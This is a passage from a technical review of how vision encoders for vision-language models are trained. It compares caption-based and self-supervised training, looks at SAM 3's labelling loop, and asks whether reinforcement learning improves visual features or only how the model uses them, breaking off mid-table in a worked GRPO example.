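$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sig}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\!\left(z_{ij}\left(s_{ij}/\tau + b\right)\right)$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other pairing, $b$ is a learned offset, and $\sigma$ is the same squashing function as in DPO. The three-photo batch gives nine questions, and a batch of 32,000 gives about a billion.

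*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) kept this loss and trained on 10 billion images with 12 billion pieces of web text. It added a small decoder that learns to write captions, describe a marked region, and give the coordinates of the region a phrase refers to. An existing detector drew the boxes for these tasks. The last fifth of training also used the self-distillation and masked prediction of the DINO family. On RefCOCO, a test of locating a described object, the score of a 303-million-parameter encoder rose from 67.3% to 86.0%. Tschannen and colleagues attribute most of that gain to the decoder, which was trained on language and machine-made boxes.

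By contrast, Bolya and colleagues relied almost entirely on the contrastive loss. They kept the 2.3 billion captioned images and the amount of computation fixed while changing the batch size, optimiser, resolution schedule, position encoding, pooling and image augmentation. Together these changes added 5.7 points to the average over the six tests, so the same objective on the same images can give quite different encoders.

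More surprisingly, their encoder with 2 billion parameters, trained this way, contained features that rivalled DINOv2 on spatial tasks. These features were in the middle layers and had largely disappeared by the output, which may be why caption-trained encoders do so badly on segmentation when researchers test only the output. To bring the features to the output, Bolya and colleagues trained the network to reproduce its own middle-layer features there, with extra guidance from SAM 2, Meta's earlier segmentation model. The resulting encoder scored 66.0 on COCO detection, which DINOv3 later matched with a frozen network. DINOv3's large lead over caption training on spatial tasks is therefore partly a result of testing caption-trained encoders only at their output layer.

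### Which encoders vision-language models use

Open VLMs mostly start from caption-trained encoders. Qwen3-VL uses SigLIP 2, STEP3-VL-10B uses a version of Perception Encoder, and Gemma 3 and Kimi-VL build on SigLIP.

Developers now continue to train some of these encoders jointly with a language model after pretraining, as Alibaba and StepFun both did. Bolya and colleagues similarly tuned one version of their encoder through a language model before release, so that the most useful features would end up at its output. The EmbeddingGemma 2 result favoured updating the encoder, but Tschannen and colleagues froze theirs in their VLM tests because earlier work on the same recipe had found that freezing it made essentially no difference.

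Some recipes now train the encoder jointly instead of freezing it, but few have so far dropped the separate pretraining stage. The encoders that Brown and colleagues trained from scratch suggest that this stage may not last. Dropping it would hardly weaken the third explanation, because joint training also uses captions and example answers.

### Is it the captions or the amount of data?

The popularity of CLIP's descendants doesn't prove that captions are what helps. The released CLIP processed 12.8 billion image samples in training and the original DINO 384 million, about 33 times fewer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, removed this difference. They trained both methods from scratch on the same 10 million captioned web images, with the same 16-pixel-patch vision transformer, for the same 20 passes through the data. DINO never received the captions. Linear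 probes gave these accuracies:

| Task | Released CLIP | Released DINO | CLIP, equal data | DINO, equal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.5 | 76.1 | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| Flower species | 89.7 | 83.2 | 78.7 | 80.7 |
| Bird species | 74.9 | 71.0 | 52.3 | 43.0 |
| Car models | 80.8 | 61.2 | 74.7 | 54.1 |

CLIP's lead on ImageNet and flowers disappeared once the data were equal, which suggests that it came from scale. On cars the lead stayed at about 20 points, and on birds it grew. A seller who posts a photo of a car usually names the model, but a self-supervised network gets no signal from the pixels that it should represent the difference between two similar saloons.

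The car result also matters to the case for RL, because the knowledge of cars that *Visual-RFT++* drew out of its model with one photograph per category probably came from earlier training, with captions a likely source.

Liu and colleagues then put both encoders into the LLaVA-1.5 recipe and tested the VLMs on 20 sets of multiple-choice questions. The version with CLIP scored 47.5% on reading text in images, and the version with DINO scored 40.0%. The scores were almost equal on general questions (46.2% for CLIP and 46.0% for DINO), reasoning (41.2% and 41.5%), and documents and charts (33.2% and 33.1%). The tie on documents and charts is weak evidence, since a third is not far above guessing on multiple-choice questions. The researchers also tried SigLIP's loss and a pretrained language model as CLIP's text encoder, and neither improved on plain CLIP.

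The study used only ten million images, a tiny set by current standards. Its DINO is the 2021 method, not DINOv3, and its shared training settings may favor either CLIP or DINO. Its findings on text still agree with those of Fan and colleagues, who used 2 billion images. They were also able to close the gap by choosing images with more text in them, so both captions and data selection can help train an encoder to represent text.

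### SAM 3 and labels made by people and models together

The strongest evidence that labels matter comes from segmentation. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe a Meta model that takes a short phrase such as "striped cat" and marks every matching object in an image or video. Drawing such masks by hand is slow, so the team built a loop:

1. A model proposes phrases for an image, including tempting ones for things that are not there.
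2. The current version of SAM 3 draws a mask around everything it matches to each phrase.
3. Verifiers accept or reject the masks, then check whether every matching object has one.
4. People correct the cases that fail.
5. The team retrains SAM 3 on the results and runs the loop again.

People did all the verifying in the first phase, which produced 4.3 million image–phrase pairs. Carion and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a language model that also accepts images, on those accept-or-reject decisions so that it could verify pairs too. The next phase added 122 million pairs. In a timing test on pictures of food and drink, the average human time per pair fell from 90 seconds to 23, and from 71 seconds to 6 for phrases that matched nothing in the picture.

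The team measured how much the labels contributed by training a lighter version of the model on different mixtures of training data. The score combines how well the masks fit and how reliably the model recognises that the object is present.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Existing public datasets | 23.7 |
| Plus 45% of the masks labelled entirely by models | 32.8 |
| Plus masks from the loop with people | 45.5 |
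| Plus both | 47.4 |
| People doing the task | 70.8 |

One per cent of the human-in-the-loop data raised the score from 23.7 to 34.0, a larger gain than 45% of the machine-labelled masks gave. The human-in-the-loop labels are better, and they also resemble the test, which came from the same project. The gains look more modest elsewhere. On LVIS, an older benchmark with many rare categories, SAM 3 had a mask score of 48.5, compared with 38.5 for DINO-X, a strong earlier system. On COCO's 80 familiar categories, it found objects about as well as DINO-X, scoring 56.4 to its 56.0. The new labels mainly widened the range of things the model can find.

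The encoder also mattered. Carion and colleagues trained the system on the same labels with different encoders and tuned the recipe for each. Perception Encoder scored 43.2, DINOv2 35.3 and an encoder pretrained with MAE 32.8. About 5 points of Perception Encoder's 7.9-point lead over DINOv2 came from its matching text encoder, since it scored 38.1 with an unrelated one. SAM 3's vision encoder had learned from 5.4 billion captioned images before it was trained on any masks, so the table above shows what labels add to a system that already has good features.

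Supporters of RL could claim part of this result. A judge scores the model's attempts, and the next version trains on the ones that pass, which is close to RL with a reward learned from human decisions. Training also pushes the model away from some of its mistakes, because the phrases for absent things include some for which an earlier SAM 3 had drawn masks, and the new version learns that nothing in the image matches them. In one comparison, adding 30 such phrases per image raised the score for recognising whether a thing is present from 0.44 to 0.68. The main difference from GRPO is that people correct many of the failures, so the model gets right answers even where all its own attempts would have failed.

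### Larger images and better tools

Resolution is the dullest candidate and one of the most effective. The largest Web-DINO gained 15.7 points on text and charts when its developers raised the image size from 224 to 518 pixels, though the larger images also cost far more computation. The results of Tschannen and colleagues allow a direct comparison between a better training recipe and a bigger picture. They probed frozen encoders of 400 million parameters for segmentation on ADE20k:

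| | 224 pixels | 384 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 37.6 | 40.8 |
| SigLIP 2 | 41.8 | 45.4 |

The new recipe, with its additional losses, raised the score by 4.2 points at the smaller image size. Using the larger image raised the old encoder's score by 3.2 points, bringing it close to the new encoder's score at the smaller size. The larger image gives the encoder almost three times as many patches, which helps only if the encoder has learned to use them.

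SAM 3 also allows a test of tools, because another model can call it. Carion and colleagues had general VLMs propose phrases, look at the resulting masks and try again until the result seemed right to them. On the test split of ReasonSeg, which asks for objects through indirect descriptions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SAM 3 scored 63.0. Seg-Zero, which uses the same VLM trained with RL to direct an older segmenter, scored 57.5. On the validation split they were about level, at 62.2 and 62.6. So giving the VLM a better tool without further training worked at least as well as training it with RL to use a worse one. The quality of the VLM still mattered, as replacing Qwen2.5-VL-7B with Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the test score to 74.0.

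When the tools were cropping and zooming, by contrast, Ma and colleagues attributed most of the gain from RL to improvement that did not depend on the tools. A tool seems to help more when it gives the model an ability it lacks, such as drawing an exact outline, than when it only provides a closer look at the same picture.

### Where labels do worse

If training on human labels were generally better, an encoder trained to name objects should at least keep up with other encoders on tasks close to naming. *PoseBench* (Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian, 2026) tested 31 encoders, without fine-tuning, on whether their features record which way an object is turned. For each of 125 objects, it compared the features of a real photograph with those of 162 views rendered at known rotations. An encoder scores near 1 if the views closest in rotation to the photograph also have the most similar features.

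Supervised classification did poorly in the researchers' measurements, although their review of earlier work describes it as a strong baseline. On real photographs, using each network's last layer, DINOv2 averaged 0.736, MAE 0.713, DINOv3 0.692 and CLIP 0.634. Two families trained on human labels scored 0.571 and 0.524, the latter the lowest of all ten. A plausible reason is that the label "mug" is the same from every angle, so a network trained on such labels does better by discarding the angle. Captions, which CLIP learns from, also seldom mention the angle.

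Results from factory inspection are more mixed. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (Gharbage, Teulière and colleagues, 2026), based on work done partly at the tyre maker Michelin, compares two versions of a small convolutional network, one trained on ImageNet's human labels and the other trained to copy DINOv3. It tests each version with its parameters frozen and after full fine-tuning on the new task.

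| Task | Labels, frozen | DINOv3, frozen | Labels, fine-tuned | DINOv3, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects on steel | 62.0 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 64.0 |
| Defects on rubber rings | 73.3 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 75.6 |
| Aircraft in aerial photographs | 72.9 | 70.4 | 82.9 | 84.5 |
| Defects in X-rays of castings | 21.3 | 7.9 | 29.7 | 27.8 |

The DINOv3 version wins by 1.0 to 2.3 points when fine-tuned on colour photographs. Those margins are narrow for a single run of each setting, and the rubber-ring test has only 39 images. On X-rays, the network trained on labels wins, by a very wide margin when frozen. Gharbage and colleagues attribute this to the difference between X-rays and web photographs. But ImageNet's pictures are also photographs, so that difference alone can't explain why one network did so much better.

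The labelled network needed far less data than DINOv3, about 1.3 million ImageNet images compared with 1.7 billion. Networks seem to learn a great deal from each labelled image, provided that the later task depends on the same distinctions as the labels.

### Speech recognition as a comparison

Speech recognition went through the same contest, with an agreed measure of the share of words a system gets wrong. In *wav2vec 2.0* (2020), Baevski, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on about 53,000 hours of untranscribed recordings. They hid stretches of the audio, and the network had to pick the right sound unit for each gap from several candidates. They then fine-tuned it on ten minutes of transcribed speech. With a language model helping to choose between likely words, it got 4.8% of the words wrong on clean audiobook recordings.

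In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's Whisper to predict transcripts, the speech equivalent of captions, for 680,000 hours of audio from the web, with no self-supervised stage. On clean audiobooks it did about as well as a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on audiobook transcripts. Averaged over a range of other recordings, including telephone calls and meetings, it made 55% fewer errors. The comparison is uneven, because the wav2vec 2.0 model had been trained to transcribe only audiobooks. It shows the value of a huge and varied supply of transcripts, but not that the self-supervised features were worse.

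Self-supervision came back for languages with few transcripts. In 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, which scales the wav2vec 2.0 method to 7 billion parameters and covers more than 1,600 languages, many with very little transcribed speech. It still needed some transcripts for fine-tuning. Vision has a similar split, where encoders trained on captions do best on questions about web images and DINOv3's method did well on satellite images, which rarely have captions.

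### Are captions a kind of self-supervision?

A defender of representation learning could answer much of this by pointing out that nobody paid for the 12 billion pieces of text used to train SigLIP 2. Like the pictures, they are a by-product of people putting pictures on web pages. The contrastive loss has no fixed list of categories, and it treats an image and its caption as two views of the same thing, much as DINO treats two crops of one photograph. If self-supervision means learning from data that nobody labelled for the purpose, then CLIP and Whisper count as self-supervised learning, the bulk of LeCun's cake, and the third explanation loses its best evidence.

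The reply is right about cost, but a caption contains human judgement about the scene, while two crops of a photograph contain none beyond the choice to photograph it. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, describe language as a lossy compressor. A photograph of a car takes a few hundred thousand bytes and the word "car" takes a few, and a person has decided what to keep. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, both encoders trained on the same pictures, so the 20-point gap on car models measures the value of that decision.

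Calling captions free data suggests that the same method will work wherever there are cameras, but captions are plentiful only for pictures that people post and describe. Matching text is scarce for video, so Bolya and colleagues had a model caption 265,000 videos and human raters correct every caption. Training on the corrections raised the model's accuracy on one captioning test from 51.9% to 71.1%, and the improved model then helped to caption 22 million videos to train the encoder. Machines wrote nearly all of that text, so it could count as self-supervision by the reply's definition, but its quality depended on the raters.

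## Whether reinforcement learning changes the visual features or how they are used

Training on captions and unlabelled images shapes the encoder before RL begins. Researchers disagree about what RL changes when it improves a model's answers. It may improve the features, so that the encoder records details it used to drop. Or the encoder may have recorded those details all along, and RL may only teach the language model to use them.

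The answer affects how much RL can improve perception. If RL improves the features, developers can reuse the trained encoder in other models, and more RL could keep adding visual detail. If it only improves how the model uses them, the gains are limited by the visual information the encoder learned in pretraining.

### Encoders that do better than the models built on them

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) attempted each of six visual tasks that need little outside knowledge both by asking a VLM and by computing an answer directly from the features of its encoder.

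Three of the tasks involve matching points between two images. The first image has one dot, the second has four dots labelled A to D, and the task is to pick the labelled dot that marks the corresponding place. In low-level matching, the images show the same scene in different light or from a different viewpoint. In semantic correspondence, they show the same part of two different animals or cars, and in object affordance, they show two parts with the same use, such as handles. The direct readout takes no training. A program compares the encoder's vector for the patch under the first dot with the vectors for the patches under the four labelled dots and picks the most similar.

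The other tasks are to say which of two boxed objects is closer to the camera, which of two paintings matches the style of a third, and which of three or four pictures shows a different object from the rest. Only the depth readout needed training, for which the researchers trained a small network to predict distances from the frozen features.

Each VLM joined one of four encoders to the same language model, Vicuna. Training changed only the projector, so the encoder in the VLM was identical to the one in the readout. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two of the encoders.

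| Task | Guessing | DINOv2 features | VLM with DINOv2 | Same VLM, blank image | CLIP features | VLM with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 53.2 | 18.1 |
| Semantic correspondence | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 38.4 | 29.7 |
| Object affordance | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 29.5 | 17.1 |
| Depth order | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 85.2 | 62.3 |
| Art style | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 | 76.1 | 53.8 |
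| Odd object out | 25–33 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 | 50.3 | 32.8 |

On low-level matching, accuracy averaged over all four encoders fell from about 68% to 22%, slightly worse than guessing. On that task and on semantic correspondence, the VLM with DINOv2 did better with a blank image than with the real one. DINOv2 had the best readout on five of the six tasks but did not give the best VLM on any of them. Developers who rank encoders by VLM scores may therefore reject one because the language model uses its features badly, which could partly explain why self-supervised encoders have done poorly in VLMs.

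Fu and colleagues then looked for where the information is lost. They repeated the point-matching and art-style readouts at every layer of the projector and the language model. Accuracy mostly held up until the final layer, where it fell sharply for DINOv2 on two tasks. Adding up to ten trainable vectors to the prompt, tuned on 1,000 examples, helped only a little. Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the projector or the language model, one at a time. On most tasks, tuning the language model improved accuracy the most.

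Tuning the language model also reduced the bias toward certain answer letters more than tuning the encoder or projector did. Fu and colleagues measured this bias by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between how often the model gives each letter and how often that letter is correct. If each of four letters is correct a quarter of the time, a model that answers A three quarters of the time and B otherwise has a distance of 0.5. On low-level matching, the distance was 0.49 for the original VLM, 0.50 after tuning the encoder, 0.36 after tuning the projector and 0.12 after tuning the language model.

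The comparison favours the readout. The program is given the five patches to compare, while the VLM has to find the dots, read their labels and work out from the prompt what "corresponds" means. Vicuna's parameters had also never been adjusted for images. But Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers trained the encoder together with the language model, show a similar drop. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may waste less of the information in their visual features.

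Other work supports the idea that VLMs fail to use visual information they already have. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, masked parts of the input to highlight the image regions that a model's deep layers already attend to. This raised accuracy in four model families without any training. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) offers the explanation that VLMs do best when the target has a name, unlike a point halfway along a horse's flank. This is close to the "verbalization bottleneck" that Chen and colleagues proposed for BabyVision.

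The language model also builds visual features, so changes to features can't be cleanly separated from changes in how they are used. According to *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025), the image vectors' information useful for segmentation grows through the first two thirds of the language model's layers, then drops steeply. At their best, these vectors compare well with strong vision encoders at matching points across images. RL could therefore improve visual features inside the language model even if the encoder stayed frozen.

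*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) studied three VLMs with CLIP encoders and disabled some of the attention through which image patches exchange information. The language models largely made up for the loss. A benchmark of questions about images may therefore not show that one encoder is better than another.

None of these experiments used RL. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned on example answers, so their result shows that there is something to gain from training the language model, by whatever method.

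### Taking RL-trained models apart

In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) examined models already trained with RL, using a "Frankenstein-style" method that takes models apart and reassembles them from pieces. They chose OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and ReVisual-R1, three families built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because the developers had released the model both after SFT and after RL.

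Average accuracy on four benchmarks of visual mathematics and logic rose at each stage in these families. To find out what had improved, Li and colleagues scored three abilities separately. Their vision score is

$$M_{\text{vis}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n^{\text{image}}\left(1 - c_n^{\text{black}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $c_n^{\text{image}}$ is 1 if the model answers question $n$ correctly with its image and 0 if not, and $c_n^{\text{black}}$ is the same for a black image of equal size. A question counts only if the model gets it right with the image and wrong without it. The vision-to-reasoning score counts a mathematics question only if the model answers correctly from the image and also from a black image with a written description of the original (which makes $c_n^{\text{text}}$ equal to 1):

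$$M_{\text{v2r}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n^{\text{image}}\,c_n^{\text{text}}$$

The reasoning score is plain accuracy on 500 mathematics problems in text. The table gives all three before post-training, after SFT and after RL.

| Score (%) | OpenMMReasoner | MMR1 | ReVisual-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 38 → 47 → 42 | 38 → 44 → 50 | 38 → 40 → 35 |
| Vision-to-reasoning | 46 → 55 → 61 | 46 → 46 → 54 | 46 → 56 → 59 |
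| Reasoning | 63 → 78 → 78 | 63 → 60 → 62 | 63 → 81 → 88 |

Only the vision-to-reasoning score rose from SFT to RL in every family. The vision score fell by 5 points in two of them and rose by 6 in the third.

A model's vision score can fall without its vision getting worse, though. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with the image, and 20 of those also with a black image. Its vision score is 60 − 20 = 40. If RL raises these numbers to 65 and 28, the score drops to 37 because the model has become better at guessing, even though it now answers more questions correctly with the image.

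The researchers next looked for the layers that handle the image. They tested the starting model, whose language model has 28 layers, on pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as the word shown or the number of objects. At a chosen layer, they replaced the visual tokens of one image with those of the other, left the text tokens alone and checked whether the answer changed. If a swap at layer 25 has no effect, the text tokens already contain whatever the answer needs from the image by that layer. Recognising an object depended mainly on the first third of the layers, while reading text, locating objects and counting them depended on the first and middle thirds.

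To test reasoning, they skipped one layer at a time while the model solved text-only mathematics problems. Skipping layers in the last third reduced performance the most.

They then compared the models' parameters. SFT and RL both changed the middle layers most, but in the middle and late layers RL's changes lay along fewer directions. In all three families, the RL models also paid more attention to the visual tokens while reasoning, mostly in the same layers. This is consistent with RL changing how a model uses its features, though paying more attention to an image doesn't necessarily mean interpreting it better.

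To test whether these changes work outside the model that learned them, Li and colleagues merged models by copying some layers from each RL model into the SFT model of the same family, without further training. The table gives the change from the SFT model in points, calculated from the published scores, for OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and ReVisual-R1, in that order.

| Layers taken from the RL model | Vision | Vision-to-reasoning | Reasoning |
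|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −2, +1, −3 | +2, +10, 0 | −5, +19, +4 |
| Middle | −3, −3, 0 | +3, +6, +4 | +2, −4, +5 |
| Late | +1, −3, +2 | +3, +4, +2 | −5, +4, +3 |
| Early and middle | −2, +1, +1 | +8, +4, +2 | 0, +4, +3 |
| Middle and late | −5, −7, +2 | +4, +5, +3 | +3, +1, +4 |
| Early and late | −7, −1, +6 | 0, +11, −5 | −5, +12, +7 |
| All (the RL model) | −5, +6, −5 | +6, +8, +3 | 0, +2, +7 |

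They conclude that RL reliably improves the middle and late layers, strengthening both reasoning and the link from vision to reasoning. Their best evidence is the hybrid in the fifth row, the only one that raised both scores in every family. But taking the early and middle layers did nearly as well, and most of the differences are within the noise, since a score near 78% on 500 problems has a sampling error of about two points.

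The middle layers have the strongest support. Every hybrid that included them improved the vision-to-reasoning score in all three families.

In MMR1, copying only the RL model's early layers raised the reasoning score from 60 to 79, while the full RL model scored 62. The hybrid's lead of at least 17 points over both models probably reflects an unstable measurement more than an effect of RL, which should lower confidence in the other results.

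Li and colleagues also ran RL themselves for 2,000 steps with GRPO and the OpenMMReasoner recipe, freezing one third of the layers in each run.

| Model | Vision | Vision-to-reasoning | Reasoning | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 34 | 21 | 26 | 46.5 | 18.4 | 37.0 |
| RL, nothing frozen | 33 | 29 | 34 | 48.1 | 14.1 | 37.8 |
| RL, early layers frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 | 48.2 | 21.0 | 34.5 |
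| RL, middle layers frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 | 46.5 | 15.5 | 35.7 |
| RL, late layers frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 | 47.9 | 16.8 | 35.0 |

They write that freezing the late layers eliminates the gains from RL, but their numbers do not support this. With the late layers frozen, reasoning reached 34, the same as in the full RL run, and vision-to-reasoning rose from 21 to 27, compared with 29 in the full run. On the three benchmarks there was little gain to eliminate, since the full RL run averaged 33.3 and the SFT model averaged 34.0.

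The firmer finding is that freezing the early layers did not lower any of the three ability scores. So RL doesn't seem to need to change the layers where the language model does its simplest visual processing.

The scores are also much lower than in the merging test, where the SFT model scored 78 for reasoning, compared with 26 here. The two tests must have used very different settings, and a tighter limit on answer length could explain such a large drop.

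### Why the encoder results point the other way

Song and colleagues found the opposite when they tested the detached encoder, which scored about two points higher on an ImageNet probe after DPO or GRPO than after SFT. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict.

The Frankenstein study's most important limitation is that it never isolates the encoder. Its early, middle and late thirds are all layers of the language model. Its description of merging is also inconsistent. According to the main text, any integrated vision encoder is copied along with the selected layers, but according to the appendix, everything outside those layers stays unchanged. The study therefore shows that RL changes the language model in useful ways, but it can't rule out that RL also changes the encoder.

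In many RL runs, the visual encoder is frozen. Song and colleagues list seven open codebases for RL on VLMs, of which four update the encoder and three freeze it. When the encoder is frozen, any gain must come from better use of its features. That gain can be large, as it was in Ma and colleagues' runs on fine visual detail.

The choice of algorithm made little difference to the encoder. The encoder's lead over SFT was about as large with GRPO as with DPO, and GRPO also led by 1.83 points on a segmentation probe. MPO, which adds an SFT loss and a classification loss to DPO, gave similar encoders.

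The training data are a more likely explanation. The GRPO run rewarded the model for drawing boxes around objects, so a small error in location lowered the reward directly. Li and colleagues' three model families were trained on a mixture of visual tasks and mathematics. In a long solution to a geometry problem, most of the tokens that GRPO reinforces concern the argument rather than the picture, so training puts less pressure on the visual features to improve.

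When Song and colleagues kept only DPO pairs with short chosen answers, the 3-billion-parameter model's lead over SFT on charts and text shrank from 3.3 points to 0.1, while its lead on vision-centred questions stayed at 2.2. Much of the lead on charts and text may therefore have come from the long answers in the original data rather than from better features.

Another difference is that a probe bypasses the language model, while question-answering depends on it. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, the encoder with the best readouts never gave the best VLM, so a two-point gain on a probe could easily have no effect on answers. Conversely, a language model that makes better use of the visual features can raise question-answering scores without changing probe scores.

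Another possible explanation for the probe results is that DPO simply damages the encoder less than SFT does. DPO worked best with much smaller learning rates, so each step changes the parameters less. However, when Song and colleagues increased the second-stage data from 3,000 items to 40,000, the ImageNet probe results improved with DPO but not with SFT. The encoder should still be close to its earlier state after the few updates that 3,000 items allow, so if it improves from there, DPO is probably adding something.

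Song and colleagues' results also suggest that roughly half of DPO's advantage over SFT lies in the encoder. With a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and a 400-million-parameter encoder, DPO led SFT by 1.9 points in the complete VLM. When they moved only the encoder to a fresh language model, the lead was 1.0 point. This estimate is uncertain because the margins are small and the two tests used different training data.

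### An experiment that could decide

No published study includes both a frozen-encoder run and a measurement of the encoder before RL. An experiment that could distinguish changes in the visual features from changes in how they are used would start from one VLM and train four copies on the same questions, one for each combination of RL or SFT with a frozen or trainable encoder. The researchers would then extract the original encoder and the two trained ones, run the readouts of Fu and colleagues on each, and attach each to a copy of the same fresh language model, giving every copy the same further training.

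If RL only improves how the model uses its visual features, the two RL copies should gain about equally, and the encoder from the copy with a trainable encoder should do no better than the original. If RL improves the features themselves, that copy should gain more, and its encoder should beat the original on the readouts and keep its advantage when paired with a fresh language model. The comparison must include the original encoder because an encoder that beats only the SFT version may have degraded less rather than improved.

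The questions should include some that depend on details no readout can recover from the original encoder's output, such as print too small for it to resolve. Better use of the existing features could improve answers to these questions only through guessing, so a gain on them would be the clearest sign of new features. The image resolution would have to stay fixed and the model could not have a crop tool, since higher resolution or cropping would supply the missing detail without changing the encoder.

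As a first step, anyone can compare the encoders' parameters from before and after RL without training a model, because the three families that Li and colleagues studied have released both versions. If a family's parameters are identical, RL changed only how that family uses its features. If they differ, running the readouts on both encoders would show whether the change improved the features.

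## Whether reinforcement learning improves seeing as much as reasoning

A model can become better at reading images even if its encoder never changes, because the language model does part of the reading. Researchers can therefore compare how much RL improves the model's reading accuracy and its reasoning without determining which part of the network changed. Most studies that make this comparison find that reasoning improves more, but one careful study finds that RL mainly improves perception.

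### Puzzles with a known correct reading

Wu and colleagues used two kinds of puzzle image to score reading and reasoning separately. In the graph-colouring task, the model sees an image of seven to nine points, some joined by lines. It lists the lines, then colours the points with as few colours as possible so that no two joined points match. In the Sudoku task, it copies a partly filled grid of handwritten digits and then completes it.

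The researchers fine-tuned two small VLMs, Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-2B, on 2,000 example answers per task. Each example combined the correct transcription with reasoning written by Qwen3-32B, a text-only model. Both VLMs started near zero at reading and reasoning. On Sudoku, supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen's reasoning accuracy by 43.6 points and its reading accuracy by 9.8. InternVL gained 44.8 points in reasoning and 0.2 in reading. On graph colouring, reasoning accuracy rose by 54.2 points for Qwen and 68.2 for InternVL, far more than reading accuracy did.

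The reinforcement learning runs started from fine-tuned versions of both models that were about equally accurate at reading and reasoning, and rewarded only a correct final answer. Reasoning again improved more than reading for both models on both tasks. After reinforcement learning, Qwen solved 31.0% of the graph puzzles when given the correct transcription, but it transcribed only 22.6% of the images exactly.

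The reading score can miss progress because it counts only whole grids copied correctly. If a model reads each of a Sudoku grid's 81 cells correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it copies the whole grid correctly about once in 5,000 attempts. If it halves its error rate, reading 95% of cells correctly, it copies only 1.6% of grids correctly. A gain of 0.2 points in whole-grid accuracy could therefore conceal a real improvement in reading digits.

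### Why supervised fine-tuning teaches reading slowly

The SFT loss weights every token of an example answer equally, and transcriptions make up only 2.2% of the tokens in the graph-colouring examples and 2.5% in the Sudoku examples. When Qwen trained on graph colouring, the transcription contributed 1.3% of the loss and 8.5% of the gradient norm, which measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the parameters.

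Wu and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the two parts of the answer separate weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda} = \lambda\,\frac{\mathcal{L}_p}{|p|} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\mathcal{L}_r}{|r|}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_p$ and $\mathcal{L}_r$ are the summed losses on the transcription and the reasoning, and $|p|$ and $|r|$ are their lengths in tokens. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the transcription counts as much as all the reasoning that follows it. The researchers tried five values of $\lambda$ and also NGDiff, a method that recalculates the weight at every step to make the gradients from both parts the same size. The table shows the share of puzzles solved from the image.

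| Training (% solved) | Qwen, graphs | InternVL, graphs | Qwen, Sudoku | InternVL, Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 9.8 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| Best fixed weight | 21.0 | 20.6 | 18.4 | 14.6 |
| NGDiff | 25.0 | 20.6 | 22.0 | 19.0 |

A larger $\lambda$ improved reading but slowed the gains in reasoning, and a moderate increase gave the best overall results. The paper lists no separate validation puzzles, so the researchers may have chosen the best fixed weight on the test puzzles, which would inflate its results. NGDiff doesn't require choosing a fixed weight and did at least as well in every case, so the finding doesn't depend on how that weight was chosen.

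Ordinary answers are less lopsided than these examples. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier measurement which found that perception made up 17.6% of the tokens in VLMs' answers before RL and 12 to 14% afterwards. Reweighting also helped less outside the puzzles. Using a public dataset of visual questions, NGDiff improved Qwen's score by 3.3 points on HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and false descriptions, by 1.3 on the college-level exam MMMU-Pro, and not at all on MathVerse.

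### Why an outcome reward is a weak signal for reading

When Wu and colleagues gave the tokens of short transcriptions more weight in RL, on graph colouring with Qwen, exact readings fell from 22.6% to 15.4% with a weight of 0.1, and to 2.2% with a weight of 0.5. The extra weight should have helped if short transcriptions were also the problem in RL.

They argue that this is because the outcome reward depends more closely on reasoning than on reading. They sampled 2,500 answers in each setting and calculated the correlation between the reward and each ability (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one). The correlation was 0.65 to 1.00 for reasoning and 0.34 to 0.43 for reading.

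An invented example shows how this happens. GRPO samples eight answers to one Sudoku image. Four copy the grid correctly, but only one of these solves it. Of the four that misread the grid, one correctly solves the puzzle as misread. The last two columns show what happens if half the reward is for reading the grid correctly.

| Answers | Reading | Reasoning from that reading | Outcome reward | Advantage | Mixed reward | Advantage |
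|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | 1 | +2.65 | 1 | +1.98 |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | 0 | −0.38 | 0.5 | +0.54 |
| 1 | Wrong | Right | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | −0.90 |
| 3 | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | −0.90 |

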